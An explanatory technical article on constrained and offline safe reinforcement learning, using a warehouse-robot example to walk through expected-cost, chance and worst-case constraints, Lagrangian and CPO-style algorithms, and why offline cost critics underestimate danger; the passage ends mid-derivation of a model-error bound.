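# Constrained reinforcement learning from offline data: expected-cost, chance-constrained and worst-case safety

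## Safety limits, recorded data and two kinds of uncertainty

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that maximise reward while keeping a separately measured harm within a limit. Researchers have applied it, or hope to apply it, to robots, cars, heating systems and medical treatment, and more recently to fine-tuning language models. In the offline form, the program learns from recordings of earlier decisions and makes none of its own until training is over. These recordings are finite and often unbalanced. They can contain thousands of examples of ordinary behaviour but almost none of situations in which something goes wrong, so a decision rule that meets the limit according to the recorded data may exceed it in use.

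### A robot with two routes

As an example, a warehouse robot carries goods from the shelves to a packing station. On each trip it reaches a junction, where it can continue through a busy aisle or take a detour. A trip through the busy aisle earns a reward of 10 but has a 2% chance of a collision, which incurs a cost of 50. The detour earns 6 and never leads to a collision. Reward and cost are recorded in separate columns, so a trip with a collision still earns 10.

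The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, such as its position and load, and the *action* is what it does next. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. "Always take the detour" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the junction". A *trajectory* is one run of the system, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, which in this case means one trip. (A real robot makes hundreds of small steering decisions on the way, and cost can arise at any of them. The example folds them into one.)

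*Cost* is the safety penalty recorded at each step, and the *cost limit* d is the most cost that may accumulate over a trajectory. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) give the example of an electric car, which must not use more energy before the next charging station than its battery holds. A Markov decision process is a sequential decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Adding limits on cost makes it a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. The definition of d does not specify whether the limit applies to the average trajectory, to nearly all trajectories or to every one.

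### Why not subtract a penalty?

A designer could combine the two columns by multiplying the cost by a weight w, subtracting it from the reward and training on the difference. In the warehouse, the busy aisle has an average cost of 0.02 × 50 = 1 per trip, so it scores 10 − w, against 6 for the detour. The best policy therefore uses the aisle on every trip if w is below 4 and never uses it if w is above 4.

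If the warehouse allows an average cost of 0.5 per trip, the best policy within that limit sends half the trips through the aisle and earns 8 on average. No weight makes this policy the only one with the highest score. At w = 4, every mixture of the two routes scores 6, so the half-and-half policy ties with the policy that always uses the aisle, which has twice the permitted cost.

The example illustrates a general problem. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, whereas a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that does not. Merging cost into reward can therefore return a policy that breaks the limit even with the correct weight. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) showed that a wider class of problems, including CMDPs, has no equivalent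 formulation with one fixed reward function. Szepesvári concedes that random decisions are hard to justify in some applications, such as self-driving cars.

In practice, the more common problem is finding a suitable weight. The weight of 4 was easy to work out because the example gives every probability. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer has no way to convert a desired level of safety into a weight before training starts. If the weight is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, training may produce nothing useful. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, searched for a weight in a different setting, a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. They needed seven full training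 runs to get within one percentage point of the target. They also object that penalties weaken accountability. The finished robot either meets the limit "average cost at most 0.5" or does not, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to change the stated figure. Cutting a penalty weight from 5 to 3 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

Penalty weights also transfer poorly to new settings. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared weighted penalties with hard constraints in heating and ventilation control, where rooms had to stay within a comfortable temperature band. The weight that did best on 30 training scenarios beat a hard constraint there by 0.2%. On 48 unseen buildings it did 3.9% worse, and in the Phoenix climate 11.6% worse, because the cost of keeping a room comfortable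 varies with building and climate. But when the scoring rule gave comfort a value below the cost of providing it, the penalised controller did better by as much as 28%. A limit therefore seems the better choice unless the designer would trade the requirement away at a known rate, in which case a penalty is suitable.

A separate safety limit doesn't help if the cost column leaves out harms that matter. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to define what counts as harm. Ray and colleagues take this objection seriously and answer it partly with a conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a person" carries over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

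### Learning from recordings

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. The robot would try the aisle, sometimes collide, and adjust. Collisions may be tolerable in a warehouse, but they are not for a car. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, with the stated hope that a self-driving car could learn to avoid accidents without having any. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with a fully trained policy and would not consider using a partly trained one. Simulators help where good ones exist. Elsewhere, the alternative is to learn from records of what people and machines have already done.

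*Offline data* are a fixed set of recorded transitions, each holding a state, the action taken, the state that followed, and the reward and cost. The learner cannot try out actions for itself. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the recordings. It may be a group of human drivers, last year's software or an alternation of the two, and often nobody knows exactly what it was. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that offline algorithms are safe during training because they never interact with the environment. The safety risk therefore arises only when the learned policy is deployed.

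The amount of danger depends largely on *coverage*, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that a new policy would visit. Suppose the warehouse has records of 10,000 trips, of which 9,900 took the detour and only 100 went through the busy aisle because drivers disliked it. The data then cover the detour very well but the aisle poorly. At a 2% collision rate, 100 trips through the aisle produce two collisions on average, and 13% of such datasets contain none.

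Published methods make quite different assumptions about how much unsafe behaviour the data contain. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) starts from a dataset with both safe and unsafe trajectories. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) deals with data that contain no unsafe examples, or at most 100 unsafe transitions and a much larger safe set. A careful operator is likely to have data of this second kind, because the better the behaviour policy was at avoiding harm, the less evidence its data contain of where harm begins.

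### When the data and the deployment differ

Offline learning has to answer what Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions, about actions other than the recorded ones. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, a policy that improves on the behaviour policy has to act differently, and so it reaches a different mix of states. A new warehouse policy that favours the aisle will meet crossing forklifts and half-blocked passages that barely occur in the 100 recorded trips, even though the building hasn't changed.

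The warehouse can also change after the data is recorded. If management adds a night shift and the aisle's collision rate rises to 5%, the records are out of date, and even the old drivers would have more accidents if they drove exactly as before. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) treats thin coverage of an unchanged environment and changes to the environment after recording as separate problems.

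"Distribution shift" is the usual name for both, which causes confusion. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the term for cases in which a mechanism that generates the data has changed, and they class a mismatch in visited states as a coverage problem. Common usage is broader, so the cause needs stating each time, because the remedy depends on it. More recordings from the same warehouse help with a policy that strays from the data, provided that they include the aisle, but they don't help with next month's night shift.

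According to *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024), most methods' guarantees assume that the target environment is the same as the recorded one. Some changes can be measured. If the only change is that the robot will carry heavy loads more often, the operator can count heavy loads at the new site and reweight the old records. But if the same action in the same situation now has different results, the operator cannot tell from the old records how different they are, so any guarantee depends on an assumption about how bad the change could be.

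### Uncertain outcomes and an uncertain model

Even if the operator knows that the aisle's collision rate is exactly 2%, they cannot know beforehand whether the next trip will end in a collision, however much data they have. This uncertainty about outcomes is called aleatoric. It comes from chance in the environment and, as *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) points out, from any randomness in the policy's choices.

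The real operator does not know the collision rate. The 100 recorded aisle trips may include no collisions, or two, or five, depending on which trips happened to be recorded, and the estimated rate changes with that count. This is uncertainty about the model, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduce it. Ni and colleagues describe it as a range of plausible environments that agree on the recorded data and differ beyond them. An *uncertainty set* is the set of environment models that the designer considers plausible, often those consistent with the data.

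A collision does the same damage whether it came from bad luck or from a bad estimate, so *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike. Its algorithm trains several models on the same data and makes the policy averse to any action whose predicted results vary widely, whether because each model predicts scattered outcomes or because the models disagree. In a simple case with normal distributions, the variance of the predicted value is proportional to σ_A² + σ_E², where σ_A measures the randomness of outcomes and σ_E the disagreement between models. Combining the two is sensible for choosing an action but not enough for stating a guarantee, because the sum does not show whether the operator should collect more data or avoid the aisle altogether.

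Everyday phrases such as "the robot is safe with 99% probability" blur the same distinction. This one can mean that 99 trips in 100 end without a collision, a standard the aisle fails because only 98 do. Wachi and colleagues' definition of a chance constraint uses this kind of probability, which is taken over the random trajectories that the policy and environment generate and does not involve the dataset. The phrase can also mean that the method behind the safety claim gives a correct answer for 99% of the datasets that the operator might have recorded. This second probability is usually called the *confidence level*, written 1−δ. The claim itself could be modest, for instance that the average cost per trip is below 3.

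One statement can express both kinds of uncertainty. If the records of another aisle show 459 independent trips and no collisions, the operator can say with 99% confidence that more than 99% of trips through it are collision-free. This is because, if the collision rate were 1% or higher, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing no collisions in 459 trips. More records would allow a more precise statement about the collision rate but would not lower the rate itself.

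"Worst case" can also refer to either outcomes or models. A worst-case constraint over outcomes allows no possible trajectory to violate the safety condition, which rules out the busy aisle if a collision there is possible at all. A worst-case constraint over models must hold in every environment in the uncertainty set. If the records leave any collision rate from 1% to 4% plausible, the aisle's average cost lies between 0.5 and 2 per trip. The aisle then meets a limit of 3 on average cost even in the worst plausible model, although the robot still has collisions. A policy with no possible collision in one assumed model has no safety guarantee if that model is wrong.

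Designers choose among three main criteria. An expected-cost constraint requires the average cost over trajectories to be at most d, so many harmless trajectories can offset a rare disaster. A chance constraint requires the probability that a trajectory violates its safety condition to be at most a tolerance α, regardless of how severe the violations are. A worst-case constraint allows no exceptions among the possible trajectories or the models in the uncertainty set. The criteria can coincide when their limits are strictest. For example, *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit on expected cost at zero, and because cost is never negative, harmless trajectories cannot offset violations. Any of the three criteria can be paired with a confidence level, because that level concerns the dataset the operator happened to record.

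## How a constrained decision problem is solved

The warehouse robot makes one decision and its designer knows every probability, so simple arithmetic is enough to find the best policy. A walking robot or a car makes thousands of decisions per trajectory, and each one changes which states it reaches later. Small problems with known probabilities can still be solved exactly. For larger ones, the usual approach is to train a neural network by trial and error and adjust it whenever the measured cost differs from the limit.

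### The formal problem

A CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a distribution μ of starting states, a reward r(s,a), a cost c(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the cost limit d. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost:

R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] and C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

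The problem is to maximise R(π) over all policies, subject to C(π) ≤ d. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is the standard treatment and covers both finite and infinite sets of states.

The discount factor makes later events count for less, which is mathematically convenient but odd for safety. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start. If trajectories have a fixed length, the designer can leave the cost undiscounted. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) does this for simulated robots whose trajectories end after 1,000 steps.

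### Counting visits

R(π) is a complicated function of the policy, because a different action in one state changes how often the robot reaches every later state. The exact method avoids this by changing the unknown. Instead of asking what to do in each state, it asks how often each state-action pair should occur. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) × [P(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γP(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ²P(s₂=s, a₂=a) + …]

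The numbers ρ(s,a) add up to 1. The expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s,a)r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1−γ. The expected total cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ.

Not every set of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, since the robot can only act in a state as often as it arrives there. For every state s′, the numbers have to satisfy

Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = (1−γ)μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a)ρ(s,a)

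The left side is how often the robot acts in s′, and the right side is how often it starts there plus how often it arrives there. This condition is linear too, so the CMDP becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the sum of ρ over all actions in s gives the probability that the best policy takes action a in s.

In the warehouse, let x be the share of trips through the aisle and y the share that take the detour. Trips through the aisle have an average cost of 1, so x is also the average cost over all trips. The linear program maximises 10x + 6y subject to x + y = 1, x ≤ 0.5 and x, y ≥ 0. The solution is x = 0.5, with an average reward of 8 per trip.

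The linear program also explains why the best policy may have to randomise. The possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. A linear objective always has a best point at a corner, so randomised policies can be ignored when there is no cost limit. A cost limit cuts through the shape and creates new corners, each on an edge between two original corners, and these correspond to randomised policies. In the warehouse, the shape is a line from "always the detour" to "always the aisle", and the limit cuts it in the middle. With one cost limit and finitely many states and actions, the best policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

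In an ordinary Markov decision process, the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the system has reached. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this property, called Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the only optimal policy of a CMDP with an expected-cost limit can violate this principle. The limit applies to the average cost over all trajectories, so trips from one loading bay may be reckless if trips from another are cautious enough to compensate.

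The linear program needs the transition probabilities and one variable per state-action pair. A simple robot in Safety Gym has 46 sensor readings, and dividing each into ten levels would give 10⁴⁶ states.

### Turning the limit into a price

Most practical algorithms work with the *Lagrangian*, which puts a price on exceeding the limit:

L(π,λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The number λ ≥ 0, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, plays the same role as the penalty weight w, except that an algorithm finds it. For any policy within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as R. The highest value of L over all policies, g(λ), is therefore at least the best reward attainable within the limit. Every λ gives an upper bound on that reward, and the dual problem is to find the lowest bound.

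For the warehouse, R = 6 + 4x and C = x, which gives

L = 6 + 4x − λ(x − 0.5) = 6 + 0.5λ + (4 − λ)x

If λ is below 4, L is highest at x = 1 and g(λ) = 10 − 0.5λ. If λ is above 4, L is highest at x = 0 and g(λ) = 6 + 0.5λ. The two lines meet at λ = 4, where g has its lowest value, 8, which equals the average reward of the half-and-half policy. The multiplier at this point is also the marginal rate at which the best average reward rises as the cost limit increases. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 would let another 10% of trips use the aisle and add 0.4 to the average reward, or 4 for each unit of cost.

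*Strong duality* holds when the lowest upper bound equals the best attainable reward. The usual requirement is *Slater's condition*, that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. The detour satisfies it with a margin of 0.5. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses such a margin to cap the optimal multiplier. If a policy's expected cost is below the limit by a margin m, the optimal multiplier is at most the gap between the best attainable reward and that policy's reward, divided by m. Here the cap is (8 − 6)/0.5 = 4, which equals the optimal multiplier. Slater's condition fails when the limit on expected cost is zero, because cost is never negative.

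Strong duality is expected for a linear program, and *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) showed that there is no duality gap for countably many states. It is less obvious for robots with continuous positions and speeds, because R(π) is not a concave function of the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for that case, assuming Slater's condition and bounded rewards and costs. The proof uses the fact that any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. If one policy is best for a limit of 0.2 and another for 0.8, some policy therefore meets a limit of 0.5 and earns at least the average of their rewards. This makes the best reward a concave function of the limit, which together with Slater's condition implies that the duality gap is zero.

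A neural network cannot represent every policy, and *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) points out that strong duality generally fails once the policy has a fixed parametrised form. Paternain and colleagues argue that the resulting duality gap is small if the network is flexible enough. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, its occupancy measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1−γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. Strong duality can also fail when the constraint must hold in every model of an uncertainty set.

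Even with no duality gap, the optimal multiplier does not determine the optimal policy. At λ = 4, every mixture of the two routes has the same Lagrangian value, just as every mixture scores the same with a penalty weight of 4.

### Learning the multiplier

A *primal-dual* algorithm improves the policy and the multiplier together. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a version now known as RCPO, which repeats four steps:

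1. Run the current policy and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Update a critic, a learned function that predicts the future total of r − λc.
3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises this predicted total.
4. Measure the average cost Ĉ and replace λ by λ + η(Ĉ − d), or by zero if the result is negative. The step size η is small.

The multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalized, rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under. Tessler and colleagues proved that this process settles on a policy within the limit, provided that the critic learns fastest and the multiplier slowest. They also assumed that some small change can always make an over-limit policy safer, so training cannot get stuck there. A robot that can always reduce its motor torque to zero meets this assumption.

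PPO-Lagrangian, which Wachi and colleagues credit to Ray and colleagues, adds a multiplier λ to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much action probabilities can change in one update. Stooke and colleagues also built on PPO, but trained one critic for reward r and a separate *cost critic* for future cost c. The two critics can be recombined for any value of λ, while a single critic trained on r − λc goes out of date whenever λ changes.

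### Why multipliers oscillate

Suppose the warehouse robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. The multiplier starts at 3.9 and η is 0.4. At 3.9, the best policy uses the aisle on every trip, so the average cost is 1, which is 0.5 over the limit. The multiplier rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, to 4.1. At 4.1, the best policy takes the detour on every trip, so the average cost drops to zero. The multiplier then falls back to 3.9, and training keeps alternating between these two policies forever.

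The average over all rounds is correct, with a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 8. But the last policy has either twice the permitted cost or a reward of only 6, depending on when training stops. A guarantee for the average need not hold for this last policy. To use the guarantee, the operator would have to store the policies from all rounds and draw one at random before each trip. Averaging the weights of the neural networks generally gives a policy that is not equivalent to this random draw. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) avoids this problem by working with occupancy measures, which can be averaged. It also tightens the limit by a margin and proves that the policy computed from its output measure meets the original limit. The proof does not cover the policies used during training.

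Real training changes the policy gradually, which produces smooth waves instead of jumps. The multiplier grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The multiplier is then too high, and the cost keeps falling. The multiplier shrinks while the cost is below the limit, and is lowest when the cost rises back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues recognised this quarter-cycle lag as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. In their equations, the waves die out if reward and cost curve in the right way as the policy changes. The warehouse's reward and cost are straight lines in x, so its waves do not die out.

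### Controlling the multiplier

The remedy Stooke and colleagues chose is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a common technique in engineering. It sets the multiplier to

λ = K_P × (Ĉ − d) + K_I × I + K_D × D

or to zero if this is negative. The first term responds to the present excess over the limit. I is the running total of past excesses, never below zero, and D is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary multiplier update. The proportional term damps the waves, while the derivative term raises the price before the cost has reached the limit.

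With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the Safety Gym environments Stooke and colleagues tested. Raising K_I alone eventually removed the oscillations, but it also made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the final reward. Adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of K_I, in tests on four environments with four runs per setting. On one task with a four-legged robot, it also achieved combinations of high reward and low violation that no setting of the ordinary update reached.

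The method still needs tuning, partly because the correct multiplier depends on the units of reward. If the warehouse counted rewards in cents instead of dollars, the multiplier would be 400 instead of 4, and every controller setting would have to increase with it. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. Training then ran almost identically when they multiplied or divided all rewards by ten.

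### Bounding the damage of each update

Primal-dual methods let the policy break the limit during training and correct it afterwards. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every intermediate policy to be close to the limit as well. Their algorithm, CPO, has to predict the cost of a new policy before anyone has run it. It starts from the measured cost of the current policy πₖ and adds a correction:

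predicted cost = C(πₖ) + E[A(s,a)]/(1−γ)

Here A(s,a), the cost *advantage*, is how much more future cost action a brings in state s than πₖ would incur on average from that state. The expectation uses the new policy's actions but the old policy's states. The prediction is therefore accurate only while the two policies visit similar states, so CPO confines each update to a *trust region*. Within this region, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the new and old policies' action probabilities is at most κ on average.

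In each iteration, CPO collects trajectories with the current policy and estimates how small changes in the network's weights would affect reward and cost. It then solves a simplified problem for the best change that stays inside the trust region and keeps the predicted cost within d. If no such change exists, because an earlier step went wrong, it only reduces cost. Finally, it shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. The multiplier does not carry over between updates, so it cannot build up as in a primal-dual method. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits the update in two, first improving reward and then moving to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint.

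Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact update the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2κ) × γ × ε_C / (1−γ)²

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The bound shows what matters, but it is very loose. Take γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1. The possible excess is then 140, although with a cost of at most 1 per step the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. Bringing the excess down to 1 with the same ε_C would require a κ about 20,000 times smaller, and training would hardly move. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a strict guarantee would take steps that are too small, which is why CPO uses the looser trust region.

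CPO still did well in their experiments. On simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered objects, it brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while a primal-dual method with equivalent policy updates often overshot or overcorrected. In one task, the primal-dual robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could. However, Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in Ray and colleagues' later Safety Gym comparison. Wachi and colleagues' overview lists no safety guarantee for CPO, RCPO, PPO-Lagrangian or the PID version. This is stricter than the original papers, but reasonable for software that replaces exact updates with estimates.

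### The remaining budget as part of the state

None of these policies takes account of the cost already incurred on the current trajectory. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget z to the state the policy receives. The budget starts at z = d and after each step becomes (z − c)/γ, or z − c if cost is not discounted. Once z is negative, a fixed penalty −n replaces the reward at every further step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy, with no multiplier.

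This also changes the criterion, because the limit now applies to each trajectory instead of the average. Sootla and colleagues proved that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy whose expected total is finite stays within the budget with probability one. Training needs a finite penalty n, which only approximates this. In the warehouse, a collision costs 50 and would exceed a budget of 0.5. If the trip then scores −n, the aisle is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02n on average, against 6 for the detour, so the robot avoids the aisle only if n is above 190. The method therefore depends on a fixed penalty again. In theory a larger penalty is always safer here, but in practice it can be too large. In Sootla and colleagues' tests on a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories over budget, but at 10,000 and above some reappeared, probably for numerical reasons.

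Because the budget is an input, one policy can work for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on random budgets between 5 and 100, and it kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than policies trained only on a budget of 60. But the method does not prevent violations during training, and each additional constraint adds a dimension to the state.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) points out that an exact gauge of the remaining budget is also a poor way to enforce an average limit when outcomes are random. With an average budget of 1.5 per trip, the aisle is acceptable because its average cost is 1. But one collision takes the remaining budget to −48.5, and no later action can restore it. The paper's offline method tracks a different quantity in such cases.

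### How often trained policies exceed the limit

Tessler and colleagues limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25% and compared RCPO with training under fixed penalties. The table shows the final values for RCPO and for training with no penalty.

| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Torque, RCPO | Reward, no penalty | Reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 24.0% | 94.4 | 72.7 |
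| Walker2d | 24.6% | 25.2% | 3,364.1 | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 26.0% | 2,610.7 | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 24.3% | 617.1 | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 26.7% | 2,989.5 | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 15.2% | 1,313.1 | 1,031.5 |

RCPO finished over the limit on three robots, by at most 1.7 percentage points. That probably doesn't matter for motor wear, but it could in other applications. The Walker2d result is more worrying, because training with no penalty stayed within the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's reward. A primal-dual method can evidently end up far from the best policy even when training without the constraint would satisfy it.

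Sootla and colleagues trained each method from five random seeds and checked the resulting policies on 100 individual trajectories each. On a pendulum with a budget of 30, no trajectory from the Sauté versions of three standard algorithms went over budget, but some from CPO and from each Lagrangian version did. On the double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the limit on average by staying under it from some starting positions and going over it from others, even though the dynamics were deterministic. In a harder Safety Gym task with a budget of 20, a few Sauté trajectories also went over budget. The other two methods exceeded it regularly but achieved better average task performance.

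The comparison applies a standard that expected-cost methods were not designed to meet. It also cannot confirm that Sauté is safe with probability one, because a policy that exceeds its budget in one of every 200 trajectories on average would still have an 8% chance of showing no violations in 500.

### Which steps need fresh trajectories

All of these algorithms learn by running the policy they are training, often for a long time. Some of Stooke and colleagues' runs lasted 40 million steps. With offline data, the formal problem, the linear program and the Lagrangian stay the same, although the transition probabilities have to come from the records. The steps that measure the current policy have to change.

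The clearest case is the multiplier update, which requires Ĉ, the average cost of the current policy. Online algorithms obtain Ĉ by running the policy. Even slightly old data can make the multiplier unstable. *Soft actor-critic* reuses stored transitions, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a constrained version of it. When the multiplier was updated frequently from samples that earlier policies had collected, it overshot badly and did not settle easily. Offline, all the samples come from the behaviour policy. PID control does not help, because it responds faster to the estimated cost but does not correct errors in the estimate. If the warehouse's 100 recorded aisle trips happen to include no collisions, the estimated cost of the aisle is zero. The multiplier then falls to zero, and the robot uses the aisle on every trip.

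CPO depends on fresh data in a different way, because it predicts cost using the states that the current policy visits, and its bound assumes that the measured cost belongs to that policy. With fixed data, these conditions could hold for one update starting from the behaviour policy, if the designer knew that policy. After that update, the data contain no trajectories from the new policy. PPO-Lagrangian has the same problem, since PPO also samples from the latest policy.

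For Sauté RL, the recorded costs can be used offline to calculate how much of any starting budget would have remained at each step of a recorded trajectory. They do not show what would have happened if the policy had acted differently as the budget shrank, so Brahmanage and Kumar class the method as one that needs online trajectories. Offline variants of all these approaches replace the missing measurements with estimates, usually from a cost critic.

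## Why recorded data can understate the danger of a new policy

In online training, if a cost critic wrongly rates an action as safe, the policy tries it and the resulting costs correct the prediction. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) points out that this correction is impossible with a fixed dataset. The errors stay in the critic, and a policy trained to maximize reward tends to choose dangerous actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe.

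### Learning future cost from single steps

A critic could learn from the total cost of whole recorded trajectories, but those totals belong to the behaviour policy. To predict the cost of a different policy, most methods use *bootstrapping*, in which the critic's own predictions form part of its training target. For each recorded transition, with state s, action a, cost c and next state s′, training repeats three steps:

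1. Draw an action a′ from the new policy in state s′.
2. Compute the target c + γQ(s′,a′), where Q is the critic's present prediction of future cost.
3. Adjust the critic so that Q(s,a) moves closer to this target.

The data include everything except a′. Perhaps nobody ever took a′ in s′, but a neural network still returns a number for that pair, based on how it extrapolates from the recorded actions.

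Suppose the warehouse's drivers always rounded a blind corner at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second and never hit anything. The critic learns a cost near zero for every speed in that range. It may well predict a cost near zero for 2 metres per second too, because the data include no trips at that speed to correct it, even though the stopping distance is four times as long as at 1 metre per second.

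Bootstrapping also spreads the error to earlier states, because the target for every state from which the new policy reaches the corner includes the wrong value. If the critic is 0.5 too low at the corner and γ is 0.99, its prediction ten steps earlier on a fixed route is about 0.45 too low.

### Why optimisation selects the errors

A policy that chooses actions for their low estimated cost tends to pick those whose cost is underestimated. If it ignored the estimates, errors in both directions would partly cancel. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 1.0, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The lowest of ten standard normal draws averages −1.54, so the lowest estimate averages 1.0 − 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.23. Under a limit of 0.5, an action with that estimate appears to cost less than half the limit but actually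 costs twice the limit. The chance that at least one of the ten appears to meet the limit is 82%. With 100 actions, the lowest estimate averages −0.25, even though a cost cannot be negative.

A constrained policy may select the most rewarding action that seems to meet the limit, rather than the one with the lowest estimated cost. This hardly changes the result, because estimates below 0.5 in this example average 0.24. Errors are also larger for actions with few records, so the selection favours those actions. If nine of the ten actions had enough records to reduce the standard deviation of their estimates to 0.1, the tenth would account for almost every case in which an action wrongly seemed to meet the limit.

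*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures this bias in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method by comparing the critics' predictions with the average cost of 1,000 trajectories under the current policy. The predictions were consistently too low in several environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic severely underestimated cost and complied poorly with the limit. Offline algorithms are likely to do worse because, unlike these algorithms, they can't collect fresh trajectories.

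Reward critics have the opposite problem, because a policy that maximises reward favours actions whose reward is overestimated. A common remedy is to train two reward critics and use the lower prediction. Xu and colleagues do this for reward but not for cost, where taking the lower value would make the underestimation worse. Cost critics also need to be more accurate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that a reward critic only needs to rank actions correctly. Adding 5 to all its predictions leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas subtracting 0.5 from every predicted cost can turn a forbidden action into a permitted one.

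### How small model errors add up

Some methods learn a model of the environment from the data and run the new policy inside it. The error in predicted cost then depends on the error in the model's transition probabilities. The usual measure is the *total variation distance* between the true and the modelled distribution of the next state, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, C(π) the true cost and Ĉ(π) the model's prediction, then

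|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ γ·c_max/(1−γ)² × (average total variation distance)

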